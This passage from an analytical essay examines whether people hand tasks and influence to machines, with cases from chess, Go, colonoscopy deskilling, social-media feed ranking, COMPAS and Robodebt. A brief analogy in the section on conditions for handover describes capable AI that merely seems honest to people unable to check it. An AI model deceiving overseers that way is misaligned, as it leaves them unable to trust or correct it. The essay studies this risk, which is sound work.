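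The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably kept some that they expected the agents to fail at, so it doesn't measure how much of all AI research the agents could do.

Outside the laboratories, use of AI has grown quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. These totals overlap, since many people use both companies' products.

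User numbers are a poor measure of how much people hand over to machines. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and ignores half of it counts as one user, and so does someone who pastes its answer into a letter to the tax office without reading it, although the second person has handed over much more.

Personal agents are better evidence because they act as well as answer. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the company opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half. Setting up an account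 doesn't show that the owner lets the agent spend money. Still, millions of people were willing to try an agent without proof that it would shop or write better than they do.

### Conditions that predict handover

These cases show that superiority is neither enough to cause handover nor necessary for it.

| Task | Were machines better? | How easily can people check the output? | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
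| Predicting patients' and prisoners' behaviour | At least as good in 128 of 136 studies | Outcome may take years | Little |
| Reading medical scans | At some findings | A specialist has to reread the scan | Partial, with a physician's final reading |
| Forecasting hurricane paths | Yes, in 2026 up to early September | Outcome known within days | Partial, with people issuing the forecast |
| Prescribing for acne | Not shown | A physician can review the choice | Nearly full after 500 patients |
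| Research tasks at OpenAI | No, 46% success | Varies with the task | Extensive |

The ease of checking a machine's work explains much of the pattern. A researcher who can throw away a bad result, or a forecaster who can adjust a storm track, loses little when the machine is wrong and can go on using it. People in the 2015 experiments lost trust in a model once they saw its errors, but they could not correct it.

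Checking may become harder as machines improve. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, compares people who train very capable AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from one who just interviews well. People in that position might refuse to delegate, as the clinicians did, or might delegate without any real check. Checking will also be harder if they have lost the skill through disuse.

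People also hand over tasks more readily when the stakes are low, because an unnoticed error does less damage. Utah, for example, began with skin creams rather than heart drugs. But high stakes don't always prevent adoption. A hurricane forecast can affect thousands of lives, yet forecasters adopted AI within two seasons because they could measure how good it was.

Law and liability can prevent people from handing a task to a machine, however good the machine is. They also determine whether competition pushes people to hand tasks over. If no hospital can collect a Medicare fee for a scan that only software has read, no hospital gains a competitive advantage by removing its radiologists. A single rule change could reverse this, because the first hospital to cut its costs would then put pressure on the rest to do the same.

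Price matters most when the person who chooses the machine also keeps the money saved. A patient who pays for a dermatologist has a financial reason to try a $5 app. But a salaried psychologist who replaces an hour of judgement with a formula saves the employer money and gives up the part of the job that required training.

There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributes, especially as several tend to occur together. Automating acne treatment, for example, is low-risk, cheap and newly legal. A change in Medicare's rules would be more informative. If Medicare began to pay for scans that no physician had read, hospitals would have the software, the legal right to use it and the savings from doing so, and their decisions would show how much the payment rule had limited its use.

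## What happens to people's habits and skills after machines win

The third premise of the trajectory argument is that when people hand over tasks, they also hand over influence that is hard to take back. One way to test this is to look at what people do once machines outperform them. They may copy the machine, lose the skill, or give up the activity. Chess has the longest record, because a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. Since then, players have copied computers extensively, but they have also become more skilful, and the game has grown.

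### Chess after Deep Blue

When Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he suspected that a human player had secretly helped the computer choose a move. He never proved it, but the sociologist Anicker (2025) explains in *When machines take over* that the accusation was plausible because a person's advice could have made Deep Blue stronger. Chess masters and programmers had written the rules by which chess programs, or engines, judged a position. An engine applied those rules to more than 10 million positions per turn, while a grandmaster calculated perhaps 100. But the masters could not put everything they knew into rules, and engines were weak in quiet positions that required a long-term plan.

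Engines have since become much stronger than any person. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(difference ÷ 400))

Anicker gives the highest human chess rating as Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the estimated rating of the engine Stockfish in April 2025 as 3642. With a difference of 760, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 0.012 points per game against Stockfish. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so this is equivalent to about one draw in every 40 games. This is only a rough guide, because engines earn their ratings against other engines.

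### Teams of people and computers

Kasparov responded to his defeat by promoting "advanced chess", in which players may consult a computer during the game. The person was supposed to supply the strategy while the computer prevented tactical mistakes. A team could do well without a great player, as two American amateurs showed in 2005 when they used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters.

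Chess teams that paired people with computers became a popular model for the future of work, in which AI would strengthen human experts instead of replacing them. Wilkenfeld still wrote in 2019, in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, that such teams were better than any computer playing alone. Anicker disagrees, writing that by 2017 a person who intervened could only make an engine play worse.

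That year, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Masters no longer had to explain what made a position good, so engines lost their old weakness. In 2019, Leela Chess Zero, an engine using the same method, overtook the best engine with hand-written rules. A former challenger for the world title said in a 2024 broadcast that ten years earlier he would have used his own knowledge and an ordinary laptop to take on a supercomputer. By the time of the broadcast, he doubted he could improve on a supercomputer's play at all.

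Nobody can date the end of this period exactly, because few tournaments have compared human-computer teams with engines alone under equal conditions. On either account, people could usefully correct the machine for about twenty years after it first beat the champion. The period could be much longer in fields that suit machines less well than chess. A hospital manager, for example, may know things about the staff that no one has recorded.

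### How players copy engines

Professional chess players use engines to prepare their opening moves, which they memorise. Wilkenfeld reports that the best grandmasters may have prepared the first fifteen moves or more when they play each other. Judit Polgár, one of the strongest players of the time, told him that by the early 2000s anyone who did not consult an engine would fall behind. The second premise relies on this kind of competitive pressure, but players handed over only part of their preparation and still made every move at the board themselves.

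Chess players sometimes memorise computer moves that they do not understand. A commentator at the 2024 world championship described a terrible "disconnect" between players' computer preparation and their own understanding. Players often make a mistake soon after an opponent leaves the sequence they prepared, so some grandmasters choose slightly weaker moves to take opponents out of their preparation early. Players have also learned general ideas from engines. For example, traditional teaching discouraged early pawn moves at the edge of the board, but these became common after AlphaZero and Leela played them successfully.

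People also judge chess by engines' assessments. A player's "accuracy" measures how closely their moves match an engine's choices, and Anicker says the concept was unknown a few years ago. Since 2014, broadcasts have usually shown a bar with the engine's assessment of who is ahead, and commentators often withdraw their praise for a move if the bar drops. In about 271 hours of commentary on top tournaments from 2013 to 2024, Anicker found that commentators who wanted to praise a move that an engine rated poorly called it good "practically speaking".

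Tournament chess rules forbid players to use engines during a game, so *a*, the share handed over in the formula for influence, is zero. Under the formula, engines therefore have no influence over the game, even though their output determines much of what players study, memorise and play. Machines can also gain influence through training and imitation, which the three premises do not mention.

Keeping *a* at zero takes effort, because players can secretly get help from computers. In 2019, the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted to using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in France. Tournament organisers now search players with metal detectors and delay broadcasts so that nobody can send a player advice in time. They also compare players' moves with those of engines, so an unusually accurate game can bring suspicion as well as praise.

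### Move quality in chess and Go

Evidence from chess suggests that players have become better at thinking for themselves, even though they can copy engines. The psychologist Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, describes a 2020 study in which Strittmatter and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to check moves from 125 years of professional tournaments. The share of moves that matched the engine's best choice rose throughout that period, and it rose faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with strong chess programs at home.

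This measure cannot distinguish understanding from memory. A player who memorises 18 engine moves will match the engine on all 18 without thinking. Anicker also cites research that found that elite players have become slightly less precise in recent years. He thinks they are probably choosing inferior moves on purpose to escape their opponents' preparation. If so, their lower accuracy may reflect good practical judgement.

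Go, an East Asian board game with far more possible positions than chess, provides a cleaner comparison because machines overtook people suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In a 2023 paper in the journal PNAS, Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Move quality rose significantly after machines overtook people. Professionals also played more moves that had not appeared before in the recorded games, and these new moves were good more often than in the past.

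Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves by professional Go players from the years around the public release of a strong Go program. After the release, players made better moves, particularly early in the game, and their errors were fewer and smaller. Younger players improved more than older ones. But the players' moves also became more similar to the program's suggestions.

One study found more novelty and the other more imitation, but both can be true. Shin and colleagues compared each move with earlier human games, so a professional who copied an unusual idea from a program would count as playing a novel move. If thousands of players studied the same program, they could all depart from tradition in the same way. Neither result shows how well the players would do in a position they hadn't prepared with a program.

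The famous Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat.

### Which of these outcomes people expected

Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion. In a 1958 article with Cliff Shaw, quoted by Anicker, they also wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue did not reach that core. Others expected people and computers to keep playing as teams because such teams were popular, but the partnership ended within about two decades.

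Wilkenfeld worried in 2019 that engines were making chess flatter and less daring. He had some evidence, since all 12 regular games of the 2018 world championship match had ended in draws, though he acknowledged that draws had become more common long before engines existed. But six of the 14 regular games in the 2023 match had a winner, as did five of 14 in 2024.

The forecasts most clearly failed to predict the growth of human chess. Stafford writes that more people play than ever before, with large increases among young people, especially young women and girls. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022, although some may have played once and never returned. Anicker finds that tournaments, prize money and streaming audiences have all grown, and that some people who aren't especially strong players now earn a living presenting games.

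Engines helped chess flourish, because the evaluation bar lets a beginner see at once that a grandmaster has blundered. Steinar Gunderson, who built a popular site that showed Carlsen's games with live engine analysis, told Wilkenfeld that the drama would not be the same without it. But the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a television series about a chess prodigy, also brought in many new players in 2020. Chess could flourish after machines won, but the record doesn't show that their victory was the reason.

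### Endoscopists working without AI

Chess players practise without a machine in every tournament game, but people who use AI at work may not get that practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

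Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

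The clinics did not assign patients at random to the periods before and after AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, so doctors may have been more hurried or seen different patients. The second group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was responsible.

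Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a smaller share than before the clinics had AI. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The same pattern would appear if doctors had lost skill by relying on the AI and the software made up for only part of that loss.

If AI did cause the fall, the evidence for machines' superiority may be weaker than it appears. Trials usually compare doctors using AI with doctors who have it switched off. In the second period, AI seemed to add 2.9 percentage points (25.3% against 22.4%), but the doctors had scored higher than both figures before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the benefits found in earlier trials may therefore come partly from worse performance in the group without AI.

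### The 2026 results from Norway

A trial in Norway did not find the same loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

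| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval included a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also excluded small polyps and used a different AI system.

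Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish figures fit this explanation. In the second period, doctors still did 47 percent of the examinations without AI, which gave them plenty of practice, so they are more likely to have become less attentive than to have forgotten how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors may lose motivation and focus.

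A Japanese study also found no decline in detection without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients at one hospital over three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at detection without AI before the study continued to improve. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. It is also unclear how much a lower detection rate would harm patients, since AI mostly helps doctors find very small growths. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that the technology reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

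### Bainbridge's irony

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why partial automation can make a person's job harder. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator therefore has to handle the cases that were too difficult for the designers, with less practice because the machine does the routine work.

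Suppose an operator in a chemical plant deals with 1,000 disturbances a year, 50 of them difficult. If a computer takes over the 950 routine ones, the operator gets 95 percent less practice, and every remaining case is difficult. The operator also has to watch the computer, although people are bad at paying attention to a screen where almost nothing happens. As the computer improves, failures become rarer and the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

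She also warned that the first people to supervise an automatic system rely on skills they gained by doing the work themselves, which their successors may never acquire. The endoscopy studies cannot test this because the Polish doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 examinations before the trial began. A doctor who has always worked with the AI might do much worse without it.

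This is the strongest support that individual skills give to the third premise. A hospital can switch its AI off in a second, but if its doctors have never learned to work without it, doing so could harm patients for years. Organisations can avoid this by paying for practice that the machine has made unnecessary, as airlines do when they make pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. Tournament chess provides such practice without extra spending, because playing without help is the point of the game.

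### The end of a volunteer project index

Some people have quit an activity in response to AI. The website decomp.dev tracked the work of volunteers who decompile old video games, or reconstruct their source code. A finished game contains machine code, which is very hard for people to read. In the strictest form of the hobby, volunteers write readable code that compiles into exactly the original's machine code. According to Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, the results let fans study a game's mechanics and modify it. One modified version of *Animal Crossing* has a calendar that continues past 2030.

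Decompiling a game used to take years in many cases. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* describes how AI models became useful for this work during 2026, at first expensive and needing a lot of human cleanup, then faster and cheaper. In October, the site's creator, Luke Street, announced that he was closing it. He objected to outsiders copying unfinished projects, completing them with AI against the wishes of the people who had started them, and rushing out poor versions of the games. He still thought AI could speed up the work considerably if people guided it well and checked the results.

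Street had built the site to make slow work more enjoyable by showing a percentage that rose as volunteers completed each part of a game. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* quotes his statement that this had become "a hollow numbers game". Volunteers had wanted to understand the games, while many newcomers only wanted to play them on a PC.

The closure is weak evidence that people have abandoned decompilation, because the site was an index and a leaderboard, and volunteers did the work elsewhere. Gameliner's *Decompilatie website stopt* reports that the site is still online for existing projects for now but accepts no new ones. Street wrote that the extra attention had attracted some people who sincerely wanted to learn. More games may well have usable source code than before, even if fewer people enjoy producing it.

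### The fall in computer science enrolment

Enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4 percent at four-year American colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent. These early figures come from 46 percent of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse (Higher Ed Dive, *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%*, 2026).

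Fear of AI is a plausible cause of the fall in US computer science enrolment, since programming is one of the things AI does best. Among recent computer science graduates, 7 percent were unemployed in 2024, one of the highest rates for any subject. But the decline in enrolment began in 2025, and its course over the two years differs between undergraduates and graduate students. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) gives the losses over both years, which is enough to calculate those for the first.

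| Students | Fall in 2025 (calculated) | Fall in 2026 | Fall over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | about 7% | about 12% | 18.4% |
| Graduate | about 19% | 10.4% | 27.1% |

The graduate decline was steepest in 2025, when the number of international graduate students in all subjects fell by about 10,000. KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026) links that drop to visa restrictions and cuts in research funding, so immigration policy probably explains much of the graduate loss. It does not explain the undergraduate loss in 2025, because international undergraduate enrollment rose by 3.2 percent that year. It may have contributed in 2026, when college applications from abroad fell by about 10 percent.

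Some students have moved to related subjects. In a survey of 130 universities for the 2025–26 school year, described in Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*, 62 percent reported lower computer science enrolment. AI programmes grew at 56 percent of institutions and cybersecurity programmes at 58 percent. *Computer science enrollment falls across the University of California* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that some parents were steering their children towards electrical and mechanical engineering.

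Computer-science enrolment has also risen and fallen before, including a slump after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that the economist Jacob Light, who studied an earlier stage of the decline, did not attribute it to AI. The possible causes he gave include a weak market for junior programmers, doubts about the value of the degree, poorer preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science. AI may have contributed to several of these, such as the shortage of junior jobs, so its effect is hard to isolate.

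### Why chess kept its players

Anicker attributes this to people valuing human participation in chess for its own sake. Spectators want to see two people struggle, make mistakes and recover, and they care about the players partly because the players care about winning. Radiology patients, by contrast, want an accurate diagnosis and have little reason to enjoy watching a doctor work. The same is true of most programming, since a shop owner who needs a website doesn't care whether the programmer found the job difficult. Students who chose computer science for the salary therefore have good reason to leave if employers can get the same product from a machine.

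This explanation fits decompilation less well. Volunteers did it without pay because they enjoyed it and wanted to understand the games, which are much the same reasons people play chess. But they had no way to keep machine work separate. Chess has rules against engines, officials who enforce them and ratings that people earn only against other people. On decomp.dev, the percentage rose in the same way whether a volunteer had spent a month on a piece of code or an AI model had produced it in minutes. Street did not think one hobbyist should have to decide which AI-assisted projects were good enough to stay.

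A decompilation project also ends once someone publishes the game's complete code, which solves the puzzle for everyone, including people who would have enjoyed working on it for another two years. Chess players can start a new game however well an engine plays, because no engine has found a sequence of moves that always wins and is short enough to memorise. If one had, players who knew it would have no reason to play each other.

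Employers can rarely protect human work the way chess tournament organisers do. A software company could ban AI to preserve its programmers' skills, but its customers would see only higher prices and slower delivery. People who love programming can still do it as a hobby, and the hobby may flourish. But most people who study computer science need a job, and a hobby like chess supports very few professionals.

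## Systems that shape daily life without outperforming people

Some very influential computer systems never did their task better than people. They spread because they were fast and cheap, and because a company or government could apply them to everyone at once. The reverse happened with the formulas that clinicians ignored even though they were accurate. Chess engines changed how people play because nobody can beat them, which fits the trajectory argument that computers first surpass people and then gain influence.

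### Four advantages a machine can have

*Where AI Provides Value* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2025) distinguishes four advantages a machine can have over a person.

| Advantage | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The same work in less time | Sharpening blurred video |
| Scale | The same work in millions of places at once | Choosing adverts for every visitor to a website |
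| Scope | More kinds of work than any one person can do | A chatbot that writes both poems and computer code |
| Sophistication | Work that depends on more factors than a person can follow | Predicting the shape of a protein |

Of the four advantages, sophistication is the closest to superiority, because it can make a machine's answers better than a person's. A machine with one of the other advantages can replace a person even if it is less accurate and less fair, as long as its answers are adequate. Schneier and Sanders give the example of customer service chatbots. Companies invest in them because they can serve any number of customers, although they often make it harder to get help.

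Schneier had used the same distinction in a talk, *How AI Will Change Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2024). He said that programs that trade shares worry people because they are faster than human traders, whereas computers win at chess because their strategies are more sophisticated. He added that a large enough change in degree can become a change in kind. For example, most drivers break traffic laws and are seldom caught. If cameras caught every violation, everyone would drive differently, even if the cameras judged each case no better than a police officer.

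### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed is the list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Early feeds were chronological, with the newest posts from the accounts a user followed at the top. Most platforms now rank posts with a program. The details vary and companies often change them, but the usual method is as follows:

1. The program collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and often from other accounts too.
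2. It estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it or share it, based on what this user and similar users did before.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that action, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first.
5. It records how the user reacts, which provides data for better estimates next time.

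In symbols, with *p* for the probability of each action and *v* for its weight:

Score = *v*(like) × *p*(like) + *v*(reply) × *p*(reply) + …

The table applies this to three posts, using invented numbers and only two actions. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
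| A news report on the council's budget | 3% | 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| A stranger's angry post about the budget | 6% | 4% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

If replies count for ten times as much as likes, the stranger's angry post comes first, but if the two count equally, the friend's photo comes first. The news report comes last either way. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a post is true or whether the user will later be glad to have read it. Because the order depends so heavily on the weights, much of the feed's influence belongs to the company that sets them.

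It is hard to say whether the program ranks posts better than a person would, because no platform ever employed people to rank them for each user. An editor who spent two seconds on each of 1,000 posts would need 33 minutes to prepare one reader's feed, and that reader might want a new one an hour later. The program replaced a chronological list, which required no judgement. Users did give up some control, since they used to decide which accounts could appear in their feeds.

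### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. Guess and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that the change made users less active and substantially altered the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other studies of like-minded content and amplified political news on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

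These results could mean that ranking doesn't affect people's politics, or that it had already affected them and switching it off didn't undo the effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this by also switching ranking on. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, about three-quarters of participants had used the ranked feed, which was the default.

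The table shows results for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. Its last column gives the effect of the opposite switch on the other 3,759.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Difference, in points | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
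| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with life.

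The accounts people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. The ranked feed contained more posts from conservative activists, and people who switched to it began following more of them. They would have kept seeing those activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This supports the idea that influence is hard to take back, and the ranking doesn't have to be better than a person at anything for this to happen.

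The evidence has limits. People who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the surveys didn't measure. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents. The study covers only one platform in 2023, and another owner might rank posts differently.

Even if feeds changed nobody's opinions, they would still have influence because they determine what people see. In the chronological feeds, 26.7 percent of posts came from news organisations, compared with only 11.3 percent in the ranked feeds. Posts in the ranked feeds averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological ones. A company that wants active users would say the ranking works better than the chronological list, but a reader who wants news could reasonably disagree.

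### COMPAS and untrained people

American courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. One of the most common is COMPAS, a commercial product from the 1990s. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about such tools, explains that the main version uses 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents have ever been in prison. It produces a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk and 8 to 10 as high. COMPAS has assessed more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

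Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Each description consisted of the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and learned after each guess whether they were right.

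The people making predictions were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent. About 48 percent of the defendants were arrested again, so someone who always guessed "no" would have been right about 52 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid built a simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 questions.

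Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, replied that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only the most useful facts, without the irrelevant information a judge also sees. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas a judge may never find out what a released defendant did. Lin and colleagues ran new experiments with 645 people and four datasets. When they used the original data and gave immediate feedback, people were right 64 percent of the time, almost the same as before.

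The results were different for violent crime, for which only 11 percent of defendants were arrested again. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and only 60 percent without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the instructions stated the true rate. But the comparison makes COMPAS look better than it was, since predicting that no defendant would be arrested again would also have been right 89 percent of the time.

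Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and scores could rank defendants by risk. In one set of data, 9 percent of offenders went back to prison. Participants read detailed descriptions of the offenders and got no feedback. The half they rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned to prison, compared with about 50 percent for a random half. The LSI-R, an older risk score, reached 74 percent, and the researchers' own statistical model reached 80 percent.

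*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* argues that most offenders who were recently violent are not violent again, but people naturally assume they will be, and a valid risk score can correct that mistake. Lin's participants likewise overestimated the risk of violent crime.

The replies are convincing about the conditions in which courts work, and they agree with older research in which formulas usually matched or beat professionals. COMPAS may therefore be better than unaided judgement in many real cases. But both experiments tested members of the public, so neither shows whether COMPAS outperforms the judges who use it.

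The two-fact formula is a bigger problem for the trajectory argument. Anyone can apply it by hand, so the sophistication of COMPAS can't explain its success. COMPAS probably spread because it gave busy courts a standardized number for every defendant. Judges can ignore that number, so its influence also depends on how much they rely on it.

### Robodebt's averaging error

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover welfare payments that it believed people had not been entitled to. The system became known as Robodebt. It was a simple calculation rather than AI, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

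1. The system took a person's income for the whole year from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to prove that they had reported their income correctly.
5. If they didn't, the government demanded money back.

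Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other half. They correctly report earning nothing while on benefits.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income according to Robodebt | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The system would show A$1,000 of apparently unreported income for every fortnight on benefits. Suppose, for simplicity, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The person would seem to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, but owes nothing.

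The calculation is correct only for people whose income was the same every fortnight, but many people on benefits do casual or occasional work. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) wrote that this should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers.

By late 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. In total, it unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It took some of the money directly from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

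In July 2023, a royal commission, which is a formal public inquiry, concluded that the scheme's calculation was flawed from the outset, frequently gave wrong results, and broke social security law. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In June 2026, a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, The New Daily (2026) reports.

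People had several opportunities to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the 2015 proposal to the Cabinet did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in 2017 that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

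A tribunal that heard appeals also rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. Human review can therefore correct individual results while barely reducing a system's influence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to challenge them. It also recommended that the government publish its algorithms so independent experts could check them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

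Robodebt was less accurate than an ordinary check by a caseworker, who could ask for payslips and see when the person had worked. The government did base the debts of about 202,000 members of the class action on payslips, bank statements and similar records rather than on averaging their income. The Conversation notes that averaging reduced the amount of human investigation. Where the government used averaging, it replaced caseworkers' checks with a less accurate method that cost less per case.

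### Whether scale counts as superiority

A defender of the trajectory argument could reply that these systems did outperform people, because no person could rank posts for millions of users or check hundreds of thousands of benefit records. AI Impacts' version of the argument already includes being cheaper or faster as ways for machines to outperform people.

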